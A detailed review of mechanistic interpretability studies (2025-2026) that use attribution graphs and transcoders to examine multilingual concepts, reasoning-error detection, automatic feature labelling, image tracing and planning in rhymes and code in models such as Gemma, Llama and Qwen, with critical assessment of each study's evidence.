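There is still no good estimate of how often a graph's predictions succeed on open-weight models. Ameisen and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.72, but on Anthropic's 18-layer model. The September 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no separate audit of the faithfulness of CLTs or attribution graphs comparable to the audits of SAEs. To measure a success rate, researchers would have to choose the prompts and write down the predictions in advance.

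A small test on Claude models suggests that such predictions can be difficult. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes ten groups of three to five CLT features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. Also showing it the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into improved the score to 0.355. The groups were deliberately hard, but most labels in attribution graphs rely on top-activating texts, which alone did little better than guessing here. In one case, two features both seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", but suppressing the second did not affect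 that answer. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes for colours, and suppressing it made the model give the code for blue when asked for green.

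## Studies by outside researchers with the released tools (autumn 2025 to mid-2026)

From the autumn of 2025, researchers at universities and other companies used the released tools to study how models handle several languages, whether a graph can reveal a mistake in written reasoning, and how a model connects pictures with words. Others worked on labelling, the slowest part of the method. Some of these studies measured how often an intervention succeeds, which the first case studies on Gemma and Llama had not done.

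### Shared concepts in five languages

Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku shares concepts between languages and has separate features for the language of the answer, but the first test on Gemma covered only the separate features. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested both findings in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They also tested whether the sharing depends on how much English the training text contains, which can't be determined from a single finished model. The five researchers work mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto, and they thank Michael Hanna of the circuit-tracer team for advice on cross-layer transcoders.

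The researchers trained their own models so that they could control the mix of languages. They trained four GPT-2-style models, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters each, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They also trained four smaller, 4-layer models on simple stories in the same proportions, and one more 12-layer model without any English. As a check, they included Llama 3.2 1B, which they had not trained themselves.

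Harrasse and colleagues also trained all the CLTs themselves, on equal amounts of each language, because a CLT trained mostly on English would have more features for English and make English look special. The CLTs for the 12-layer models have 24,576 features per layer. GPU memory limited the Llama CLT to about 4 features per residual stream dimension, compared with 32 for the other models. They made the graphs with circuit-tracer, and the replacement scores were between 0.75 and 0.8.

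To measure how far a feature is shared, the team took the 100 text sequences on which it was most active and worked out the share $p_l$ that came from each language $l$. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active only on French scores 0, one split evenly between French and German scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five languages scores 1.

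In the 12-layer models, the average score is low in the first layers, rises in the middle and falls again towards the output. The curve has the same shape whether 90% of the training text is English or none of it is. Llama shows a similar pattern, apart from a jump in the last layer that the authors suspect comes from the CLT's training. The 4-layer models show no rise and fall, perhaps because they are too shallow. Many features in the earliest layers respond to a single token, and most tokens belong mainly to one language, so the low scores there don't necessarily mean that the model processes each language separately in those layers.

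The graphs are consistent with the scores. For prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", in all five languages, supernodes in the middle layers are active in several languages, while those near the input and output are mostly specific to one. Prepositions are an exception. When the model completes "It was a piece", the features involved are specific to English throughout.

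This is good evidence that models share concepts between languages. It also adds to the original finding by showing that the sharing doesn't require English, since a model that has never seen English develops the same shared middle layers. Earlier studies had suggested that models in effect translate other languages into English, process them there and translate back, which this model can't do. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the sharing is a property of the architecture, but that goes further than their evidence, which comes mostly from small models of one design.

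The evidence on how models choose the output language is more mixed. Lindsey and colleagues described features in Haiku's early layers that indicate the language of the coming answer, for instance after an opening quotation mark. Harrasse and colleagues found such features in some contexts but not consistently. In their models, the choice depends mainly on a few features in the last layers, each active on at least half of the tokens in its language. The language that dominates the training text has fewer of these features, perhaps because it is the default and needs less marking. This matches the privileged place of English in Haiku.

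To test these features, the team zeroed those for one language and added those for another, using activations from a translation of the prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but it usually reached first place only after the team changed further features or tried a range of strengths. The team concludes that such interventions "reliably" shift the language but gives no success rate, and the experiments as described don't support that word. The features clearly influence the output language but seem to be only part of what determines it.

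The paper's figures for overlap between language-specific features are best ignored. Harrasse and colleagues report that 77% to 89% of the features specific to one language are also specific to another. By their definition, at least half of the sequences that activate a language-specific feature must be in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its activating sequences were split evenly between them, so the overlap should be close to zero. Either the definition or the calculation must differ from what the paper describes.

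### Why the models do worse in Arabic

To study why performance differs between languages that share so much, Harrasse and colleagues looked at prompts that the models complete correctly in English but not in other languages, and published more than 40 circuits. One prompt was "The opposite of 'men' is", followed by an opening quotation mark. Models that answer correctly have a supernode linking men and women, which competes with another that copies "men" from the prompt. In Arabic, the linking supernode is missing when 90% of the training text is English but present when 50% is.

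The team strengthened the linking supernode and weakened the copying one, which corrected the answer in every failed example they describe. However, they tried values from 1 to 30 to strengthen and from −1 to −30 to weaken, and kept what worked best. Strongly amplifying features associated with "women" would probably make that word more likely whatever had caused the mistake. The intervention therefore shows that the model can use these features, but it is weaker evidence that their absence caused the mistake.

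The researchers also found a likely cause in the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Although it was trained on equal amounts of text in each language, it splits Arabic into about 1.97 tokens per word, against 1.53 for English. By their measure, 89% of the Arabic tokens carry no meaning on their own, compared with 58% for English. The model's first few layers have to reassemble the words, and the more a language is split up, the weaker the connections from its tokens to the supernodes that matter for the task (a correlation of −0.82).

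Further training on Arabic, Chinese or German mainly changed features in the late layers, as one would expect if the middle layers were already adequate. It improved the reassembly of words in Arabic and German but worsened it in Chinese. The researchers guess that the model was memorising Chinese rather than learning rules for it.

### Predicting reasoning errors from graphs

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) examined whether attribution graphs for correct and incorrect reasoning steps differ measurably in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers compared the graphs without trying to interpret them.

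The team trained their own per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with 131,072 features per layer and a TopK rule that kept 128 active on each token. Training used 10 billion tokens of web text and 32 H200 chips. The researchers then had the model solve problems in writing, split each solution into steps, and used circuit-tracer to draw a graph at the last token of every step.

They reduced each graph to a list of numbers of three kinds:

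- General statistics, such as how many features remain after pruning, how probable the top token is and how spread out the model's predictions are.
- Statistics on the nodes, such as the average and maximum activation of the features, how much influence they and the error nodes have, and how many features are active in each layer.
- Measures of the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are connected, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and how short the shortest path is from the prompt to the output.

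A classifier built from many small decision trees learned to predict from this list whether the step was wrong. The numbers don't describe what the features mean, so nobody had to label the features.

Training the classifier required many steps labeled as correct or incorrect. Two of the three datasets consist of generated expressions, one with true and false values and the other with single-digit arithmetic. For these, the team kept a step only if a larger Llama model and an automatic check gave it the same label. The third, GSM8K, contains school word problems, and only the larger model labeled its steps. In all three, the team discarded every step after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number should count as correct.

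Zhao and colleagues compared the classifier with ten other methods. Five used only the model's output probabilities or logits, for example by treating a step as suspect if the model was unsure of its last token. Three of the rest followed how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer, and two were probes trained on that state. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for the graph classifier and for whichever other method did best on each measure:

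| Task | Steps | Share wrong | AUROC: graphs | AUROC: best other | False alarms when catching 95% of errors: graphs | Same: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| Word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% | 86.3% |

The graphs did best every time, and on arithmetic by a wide margin. Even so, the classifier would be poor at detecting errors in practice. About 12 of every 1,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, and catching 95% of them would mean also flagging about 366 correct steps, so only about 3% of the flagged steps would be errors. Zhao and colleagues don't propose the method for practical use, since drawing a graph for every step takes orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives.

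The comparison with the probes is less convincing than it looks in the table. Like the graph classifier, the probes were trained on labelled examples, yet on arithmetic they scored only about 54%, far below several methods that need no training. On two of the three tasks, the probes did best on the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. Wrong steps are rare, so the probes may have had too few examples of them to learn from. A probe designed for such imbalanced data might do considerably better, and it would need much less compute than a graph.

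The paper describes the difference between right and wrong steps as a "structural fingerprint", but the graph's shape contributes least to it. On arithmetic, the AUROC fell from 92.5% to 90.9% without the measures of shape, to 89.6% without the general statistics, and to 88.3% without the node statistics. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in how active and influential the features are, though each group of measures can partly substitute for the others.

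The classifier also transfers poorly between kinds of task. When the team trained it on arithmetic and tested it on word problems, it scored 57.0%, less than the best method based on logits. After training on true/false expressions it scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. A single classifier trained on all three datasets did about as well as separate classifiers on arithmetic and word problems, but on true/false expressions it scored 65.2% instead of 75.9%. A developer would therefore need labelled mistakes from each kind of task.

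Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct the model's mistakes by changing individual features. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. In another example, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42, and strengthening a multiplication feature changed the answer to the correct −41.

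These two examples show that a graph can lead a researcher to a useful intervention, but not how often this works or whether switching off the multiplication feature would make the model fail problems it already gets right. It is also unclear whether the interventions have much to do with the classifier, which learned from totals and averages and had no information about which feature stood for multiplication.

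### Errors in code and other failures

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, applied the same approach to computer programs. The study is an extension rather than an independent replication, because Zheng Zhao of Edinburgh, the first author of the Meta study, is also an author here. The other authors are at the University of Illinois and three institutions with ties to Singapore or industry. The team used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B with Google's Gemma Scope transcoders as supplied, and drew a graph for each line of code that the model wrote in Python, Java and C++.

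They report that the graphs predict errors better than the model's confidence or the path of its internal states, and that changing selected nodes can repair faulty code. Another language model, GPT-4o, labeled each line of code, so the classifier learned to predict those labels, which may not match whether the program works.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from 57 failures on tests of instruction-following, programming and mathematics. It also compares Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same cases. Some patterns were consistent, such as which layers mattered most, but no single property of the attribution graphs clearly separated the failures into types. This doesn't contradict the Meta study, which tested whether wrong steps could be told from right ones, a different task from telling failures apart. The sample is also small,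 but the result is another reason to doubt that graph statistics can be used to identify what kind of mistake a model has made.

### Grouping features without hand labelling

The LessWrong post on probe prompting had proposed a way to automate the labelling of graphs. A fuller version with large-scale tests, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), appeared in June. Birardi and Paulo worked on Gemma 2 2B and used the public CLT of 2.5 million features as supplied. Giuseppe Birardi is at the company Orma Lab. Gonçalo Paulo is at EleutherAI and co-wrote the 2025 joint report with many others.

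Their method examines each feature on several related prompts to make its role clearer. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes four or five variations, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records where in each sentence every feature is most active, and fixed rules then assign the feature a role and a name. One feature in layer 20 is most active on the word "is" in the original prompt. In the variations it is most active on "is", "the" or "as", whenever "capital" is about to follow. The rules therefore name it "Say (capital)" rather than after the word "is". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

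On the Dallas graph, the program put 458 features into eight supernodes, including Texas, Austin and "Say (Austin)", which carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. The published hand-labelled graph has 21 features in five supernodes, which carry 30%. The automatic version is more complete, but a person checking it would have to look at over twenty times as many features.

Birardi and Paulo tested the supernodes with 44,596 interventions. They suppressed the features for one answer, strengthened those for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. In one comparison, they tried to make Gemma answer "Austin" to prompts about cities in each of the other 49 states. This worked 40 times with Texas features chosen by automatic labels and 38 times with those chosen by human labels, a negligible difference. It never worked with random features, and it worked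 at most 6 times with the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels. The human labels covered only the Texas side, because nobody had labelled the other 49 graphs by hand.

The full test used every pair of states and three new kinds of question:

| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
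| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than the original Dallas experiment on Gemma, which tested only a single swap of one state for another. The interventions also let attention change in response, unlike constrained patching. The method was developed on the capitals and did about as well on the books, so it isn't limited to one topic. It clearly failed on the paintings, and the researchers can't tell whether their labels, the graphs or the CLT caused the failure.

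Each percentage is a best result, because for every pair Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes and, if the standard strength failed, searched for a strength that worked. They ran a similar search with the random features, so the advantage over them is real, but someone who fixed the procedure in advance should expect fewer successes. Some combinations also include features that directly promote the new answer. Success with those shows that the program found the right output features, but is weak evidence about the intermediate step.

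The random controls also revealed a problem for other studies. In three of the four sets, suppressing random features weakened the original answer more than suppressing the labelled ones did, but it didn't move the model towards any particular new answer. So if a model stops giving the right answer when a researcher suppresses a group of features, that is only weak evidence that the labels are correct. A switch to a specific answer that the labels predict is much stronger evidence.

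Other work on the same problem includes *ADAG* (2026), short for "Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs". Birardi and Paulo's own rules cover only short English questions that require two steps. The rules rely on a list of English function words, and Birardi and Paulo found that this part doesn't carry over well to French.

### Tracing an image through Gemma 3

The original case studies all used text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to images. Four of the five authors are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, in which a separate vision encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens that the language model processes along with the text. The team trained its own PLTs on text and pictures, which took about 60 hours on eight H100 chips. It also adapted circuit-tracer to Gemma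 3's image handling, which lets every image token receive information from all the others.

For a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", the model's graph leads from visual features for planets to a feature that represents Mars as both a word and an image. Features for rockets and space shuttles are also active, though the picture contains neither. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from a graph for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. In general, they found that features combining an image with its meaning appear only from about layer 20 of 34.

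They also looked into why the model counts five fingers on a hand that has six. In the graph, a visual feature for a hand leads to features for "five", but they found no feature for six objects. They conclude that the model recognises a hand and gives the usual number without properly counting. This is plausible, though a feature's absence from a graph is weak evidence.

The study covers only a handful of pictures, and Yang and colleagues judged the interventions by looking at the outputs, without measuring a success rate. They ran the interventions on the replacement model, not on Gemma itself. People grouped all the features by hand, which was harder than with text, where features come with example sentences. An image token has no obvious meaning, so the team mapped which parts of the picture the vision encoder attended to, but these maps often missed the relevant part. Collecting examples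 for about 1,000 features in a single graph took another 20 hours on an H100.

### BluelightAI's transcoders for Qwen 3

The circuit-tracer team had trained only PLTs for Qwen 3. BluelightAI, a company that sells software for analysing data and models, released CLTs for the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters as *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025). The company's *Mapping Concept Evolution* puts the total number of features at over 573,000. According to Hansen, who trained the CLTs, they work with the circuit-tracer library.

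The only worked example is BluelightAI's own. *Circuit Tracing with the Qwen3 Cross-Layer Transcoders* traces the prompt "Fact: The president of the United States in 2010 was". The 1.7B model gives "Barack" a probability of 74%. The graph contains four groups of features, for the word "president", years around 2010, events of that period, and the instruction to name a political figure.

When the company switched off the year features, the model named a range of presidents, but none from the 2010s. With the features for events weakened, it named presidents from the 1970s and 1980s. Without the features for "president" or for naming a politician, it continued the prompt with filler words. The changes to the date features are the most persuasive, because the model still names presidents but gets the period wrong, as the labels would predict. But the evidence comes from a single prompt, chosen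 by a company with a product to promote, and there are no controls with random features.

### What could be reused and what had to be rebuilt

| Study | Model | Transcoders | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrasse and colleagues | own small models; Llama 3.2 1B | trained their own CLTs | by hand, helped by automatic descriptions |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | trained their own PLTs | none for the classifier; by hand for two interventions |
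| He and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | Gemma Scope, as supplied | none for the classifier |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma 2 2B | public CLT, as supplied | fixed rules |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | trained their own PLTs | by hand |
| BluelightAI | Qwen 3 1.7B | trained its own CLT | by hand |

Nearly all of these groups drew their graphs with circuit-tracer or the Neuronpedia service built on it, and only the vision study describes having to change the code. Transcoders have been harder to reuse because each set fits one model and the kind of data it was trained on. Four of the six groups trained their own, which strengthens the evidence because the findings don't all depend on the same auxiliary networks. But having to train transcoders prevents many researchers from using the method. Harrasse and colleagues needed thousands of GPU-hours to train their models and CLTs,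 and they warn that this may keep others from repeating the work.

Manual labelling has been the main limit on how many prompts a study can cover. The three groups that labelled by hand present selected examples and give no overall success rate for their interventions. Yang and colleagues say the human effort made it difficult to evaluate their circuits quantitatively. BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* describes circuit tracing as "very much a manual procedure". Zhao and colleagues could cover hundreds of thousands of steps because their classifier does not use the features' meanings. Birardi and Paulo did use the meanings and still ran tens of thousands of tests, but only on one kind of factual question, for which the expected intermediate step is easy to specify in advance.

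## Planning in rhymes: tests with feature circuits on Gemma and Qwen (August 2025 to April 2026)

Anthropic's team had expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes but found that it planned them. None of the early replications tested this result. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the same carrot couplet and found no planning. Hanna and Ameisen then studied five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the larger ones identify the rhyme early but seldom write the line so that it leads to that rhyme.

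Nainani and colleagues are at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Queen Mary University of London, or are unaffiliated. Hanna and Ameisen are much closer to the original work, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did this study as an Anthropic Fellow. But their couplet result limits the original finding rather than confirming it, so a wish to confirm that finding is unlikely to explain the result.

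### Two criteria for planning

Nainani and colleagues wanted a definition of planning that a program could apply to any text. Suppose that a model is about to write the token $y_n$ and will write $y_m$ some time later. Take a feature $f$ in layer $\ell$ that is active at an earlier position, and let $d_f$ be the direction it writes. The feature counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria:

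- Future-token encoding. The program converts $d_f$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the same matrix that produces the model's logits. The later token $y_m$ must be among the $K$ highest.
- Precursor influence. The program subtracts $\alpha d_f$ from the activations at the earlier position, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and lets the model write again. The next token $y_n$ must change, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must disappear.

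If a feature meets the first criterion but affects $y_m$ only immediately before the model writes it, the model is improvising. Nainani and colleagues answer "can't say" when $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or when the intervention produces nonsense.

These criteria don't quite match forward and backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define them. They are stricter than the definition of forward planning, because a feature that determined the last word without altering the words before it would fail. But they are looser than the definition of backward planning, because they only require the words in between to change, and don't check that the original words led up to $y_m$ in particular.

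Testing every feature at every position would take far too long. Nainani and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope with 16,384 features in each of Gemma's 26 layers, which gives about 43 million combinations of feature and position for a 100-token prompt. (They give 4.2 million, apparently a slip.) Their program therefore starts by finding 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that together recover at least 60% of the model's prediction of $y_n$. It discards those that don't promote any later token, and groups the rest by position and by the token they promote. Each group has about 50 members, which the program suppresses together. If a group passes, the program searches backwards for the earliest position at which suppressing it still removes $y_m$.

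### A crunchy habit

The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." This is a decent rhyme, and "habit" is also one of Haiku's two candidate words. Nainani and colleagues ran their program on each token before "habit" and found no features that met both criteria.

They also examined by hand the circuit for "habit", which contains about 26,000 combinations of feature and position. One group of features responds to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that promote "habit" affect the output only at the last step. So Gemma seems to have improvised, combining a sound with a theme once it reached the end of the line.

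Nainani and colleagues call this a working hypothesis, and they report the result for only one prompt. Even in Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so one failure is weak evidence about how Gemma usually writes verse.

The method could also have missed a plan. Nainani and colleagues used SAEs rather than transcoders, and the SAEs came from the base model, although the instruction-tuned model wrote the line. If none of the SAE features represented "habit" at an early position, the program had nothing to suppress. The program would also miss a plan for a sound rather than a specific word. A feature for "end with something like *-abit*" might promote word fragments but not "habit" itself, and would then fail the first criterion even if it determined the rhyme.

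### Planning in short programs

Nainani and colleagues did find planning with the same method when Gemma wrote code. They used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of short Python tasks with tests for checking answers. They could label 24 of the 60 tasks they took from those the instruction-tuned model solves, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The model could switch between planning and improvisation from one token to the next within a program.

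In one task, Gemma must sort a list of pairs by their second element. It writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 selects the second element because Python counts from 0. When the model predicts the comma after `marks`, features on the word `sorted` already promote the "1" that comes eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. The comma is useful only if the model will specify how to sort, so this looks like a real case of choosing a token for the sake of a later one.

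Another example is much less convincing. Asked to compute tetrahedral numbers, Gemma correctly uses the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues trace its plan to write the "2" in that formula back to a feature that first becomes active at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. Suppressing the feature did change the program. But at "find", Gemma has read only that it should write a function to find something. Gemma can't use later words when it processes earlier ones, so the feature can't have represented a plan for the tetrahedral formula at that point.

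The example shows that a feature can meet both criteria without being a plan. Subtracting a strong signal early in a text may change many later tokens, including the one in question. Birardi and Paulo's random controls suggested the same problem. The count of 13 planning tasks may therefore be too high.

Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with the base model, which solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan. That fits their examples, although the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

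### How Qwen chooses "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen began with a much simpler kind of planning than rhyming. They gave the Qwen 3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by one completed example. The answer is "an accountant". The model has to write the article before the noun, and choosing "an" rather than "a" requires information about the noun, which begins with a vowel.

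The dataset has 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning anything. Hanna and Ameisen therefore measured recall separately for each article, meaning the share of "an" cases in which the model writes "an", and likewise for "a":

| Qwen 3 model | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
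|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | above 0.8 | 0 (always writes "a") |
| 4B and 8B | above 0.8 | in between, rising with size |
| 14B | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the small models completed most of the descriptions with the intended noun. The result is similar in a second task that uses numbers. After a story in which there were five dogs and four left, the model must write "there is 1" rather than "there are 1". Small models get the number right but the verb wrong.

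To see how the 14B model succeeds, Hanna and Ameisen drew attribution graphs with circuit-tracer and the library team's per-layer transcoders, which have 163,840 features per layer. In the graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" are already active on the word "is". They feed into features that promote the word "accountant" or its beginning, and these feed into features that promote "an". As in Haiku, the features used for planning are ordinary features for the word.

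The team then identified planning features automatically across the dataset. A feature counted if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten top-activating texts. They ran three interventions:

- Ablation. They took the examples a model got right and set its planning features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell for "an" but hardly changed for "a".
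- Boosting. They took the examples a model got wrong and multiplied the planning features by 5. This made "an" much more likely where it was correct, including in the 4B and 8B models, and again did almost nothing for "a". Multiplying random features did not help.
- Direct effects only. They repeated both interventions while holding all other features at their original values. Ablation now did less harm, and boosting hurt as often as it helped.

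In the third intervention, freezing the other features made a large difference, so the planning features must work mainly through later features, such as those that promote "an". This rules out the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" directly because the directions for the two words happen to be similar. In that case, freezing the other features should have made little difference.

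The lack of an effect on "a" also makes sense, because "a" is the more common article and a model can write it by default. It needs the plan only to write "an". The 4B and 8B models seem to have the necessary circuit but not to use it reliably, since many planning features are active when they correctly write "an" and far fewer when they don't.

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because the representation of "accountant" leads to both the word and the article that suits it. But the plan reaches only one word beyond the next one. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single expression, without planning, though Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the same kind of circuit appears.

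The circuit works less well for Spanish gender agreement, where the models have to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. Recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, the models had few planning features, and changing those had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen's Spanish is too weak. They conclude that the models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with common, easy ones, and have no general planning mechanism.

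### How Qwen finds a rhyme

For the rhymes, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen 3 32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, from first love to animals and wildlife. Because the lines were new, the models were unlikely to have memorised the continuation. Each of the five smaller models then wrote a second line, and Hanna and Ameisen used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the last words rhymed. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if a matching vowel was enough, as in "craze" and "page". After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", for example, the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 8B model failed to rhyme, writing "A love that time cannot undo".

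The researchers drew graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one, the first line ends in "stayed" and the 14B model answers with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models' graphs suggest the following process:

1. On the last word of the first line, some features mark the end of a line of poetry and others represent the sound of "stayed".
2. The model starts the second line with little regard to the rhyme.
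3. Towards the end of that line, features become active that signal that the line is nearly over.
4. These make attention heads look back to the end of the first line and copy the features for its sound.
5. The copied features promote words with that sound until the model writes one, and the end-of-line features then bring the line to a close.

Attribution graphs don't show why attention moves, so the team had to test steps 3 and 4 by intervention. Strengthening the features that signal a nearby line ending made most models rhyme more than two words early. When the team reversed these features, the share of successful rhymes fell from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Reversing the end-of-line features on the first line had a similar effect. The researchers also found the five attention heads that depended most on the signal and blocked their attention to earlier text. This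 reduced rhyming too, but by less.

Qwen mainly keeps the sound available at the end of the first line and retrieves it when producing a rhyme. In Haiku's graph, by contrast, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the second line begins.

### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

To test whether the sound features could still be some kind of plan, Hanna and Ameisen changed them at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for that line's sound by −3 and added the corresponding features from another couplet at 7 times their original strength. The model then wrote a new second line.

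The 14B model matched the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or about 60% counting words that matched only the vowel. Almost none of these matches could be chance, because the new rhyme came from an unrelated couplet. Features at the end of the first line therefore help determine a word the model writes several words later, which is forward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the model's normal success rate of 60%, which makes the steering look more effective than it should. The 60% covers all the couplets, but they intervened only on those that the model had rhymed correctly, where its normal success rate was 100%. Their rules for finding sound features also missed many of them, so the old rhyme may have partly survived the intervention.

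The steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than randomly sampled lines did. By Nainani and colleagues' second criterion, this change would count as evidence of planning. But Hanna and Ameisen also asked whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme.

In an invented example of this test, the original line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", and the team steers the model towards words like "night". If the model plans backwards, it might write "Hope flickers dimly in the night", because "in the" prepares for that word. The team then removes the last word from both lines and has the model complete each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. "Hope flickers dimly in the" should lead to a word like "night" more often than "Hope flickers where the shadows" does.

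In the actual experiment, it made almost no difference which line the model completed. Without steering, the models still returned to the old rhyme in nearly 60% of the lines they had written under steering, so the new wording evidently did not commit them to the new rhyme. Steering changed both the line and its last word, but the changed wording did not lead up to that word. This is why Hanna and Ameisen find forward planning but no strong backward planning.

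The test is limited because the team steered the models towards a sound, which many words share, rather than a specific word. A representation of "night" would favour writing "in the" first, but a representation of only the "-ight" ending would constrain the earlier words much less. The result therefore fits the graphs, in which most couplets show features for a sound but not for a particular final word. It doesn't show what Qwen would do if it represented a specific word in advance.

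Lindsey and colleagues also did not report the same test for Haiku. Haiku may plan backwards more than Qwen does, but nobody has measured the two models on the same scale.

### Planning a few words ahead

A minority of the larger models' couplets involved features for a specific word. For example, in a line ending in "in the night", a feature that promotes "night" is active before the model reaches that word. Hanna and Ameisen call these "say X" features and suspect they help produce whole phrases.

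To test this, they used the features to steer the models on 100 fragments of simple children's stories, where the models had no reason to plan a rhyme. One fragment normally led to a girl named Mia seeing a cat and starting to follow it. With the "night" feature strengthened, she "saw a cat in the night". A feature for "dream" led to "a recurring dream" or "the American dream".

A successful output had to contain the word, remain coherent and prepare for the word with a suitable phrase. A program checked the first condition, and Claude judged the second. People checked Claude's judgements and assessed the third condition on a sample. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in just 10% of cases. Steering some features hardly ever produced their word, and strong steering often put the word where it made no sense.

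When these features do work, the plan covers a short phrase rather than a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen think the features may be the beginnings of a planning mechanism in larger models, but say the features' role still needs confirmation.

### Injecting a rhyme at the line break

Neither study repeated Anthropic's most distinctive experiment, in which injecting "green" changed the line's ending only when done at the line break. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with the circuit-tracer team's public CLTs and separately written code. Gemma never rhymed when given only one line, so Jacopin prompted it with a complete couplet followed by the first line of another, and it then rhymed 78% of the time.

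In one prompt, the third line ends in "about", and the model has to supply the last word of the fourth. Jacopin suppressed the features for words like "about" and injected one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 at the final position and stayed near 0.00000005 at all the others. The graph of these probabilities has one sharp peak and looks like Anthropic's, and the first version of the paper presented it as a replication.

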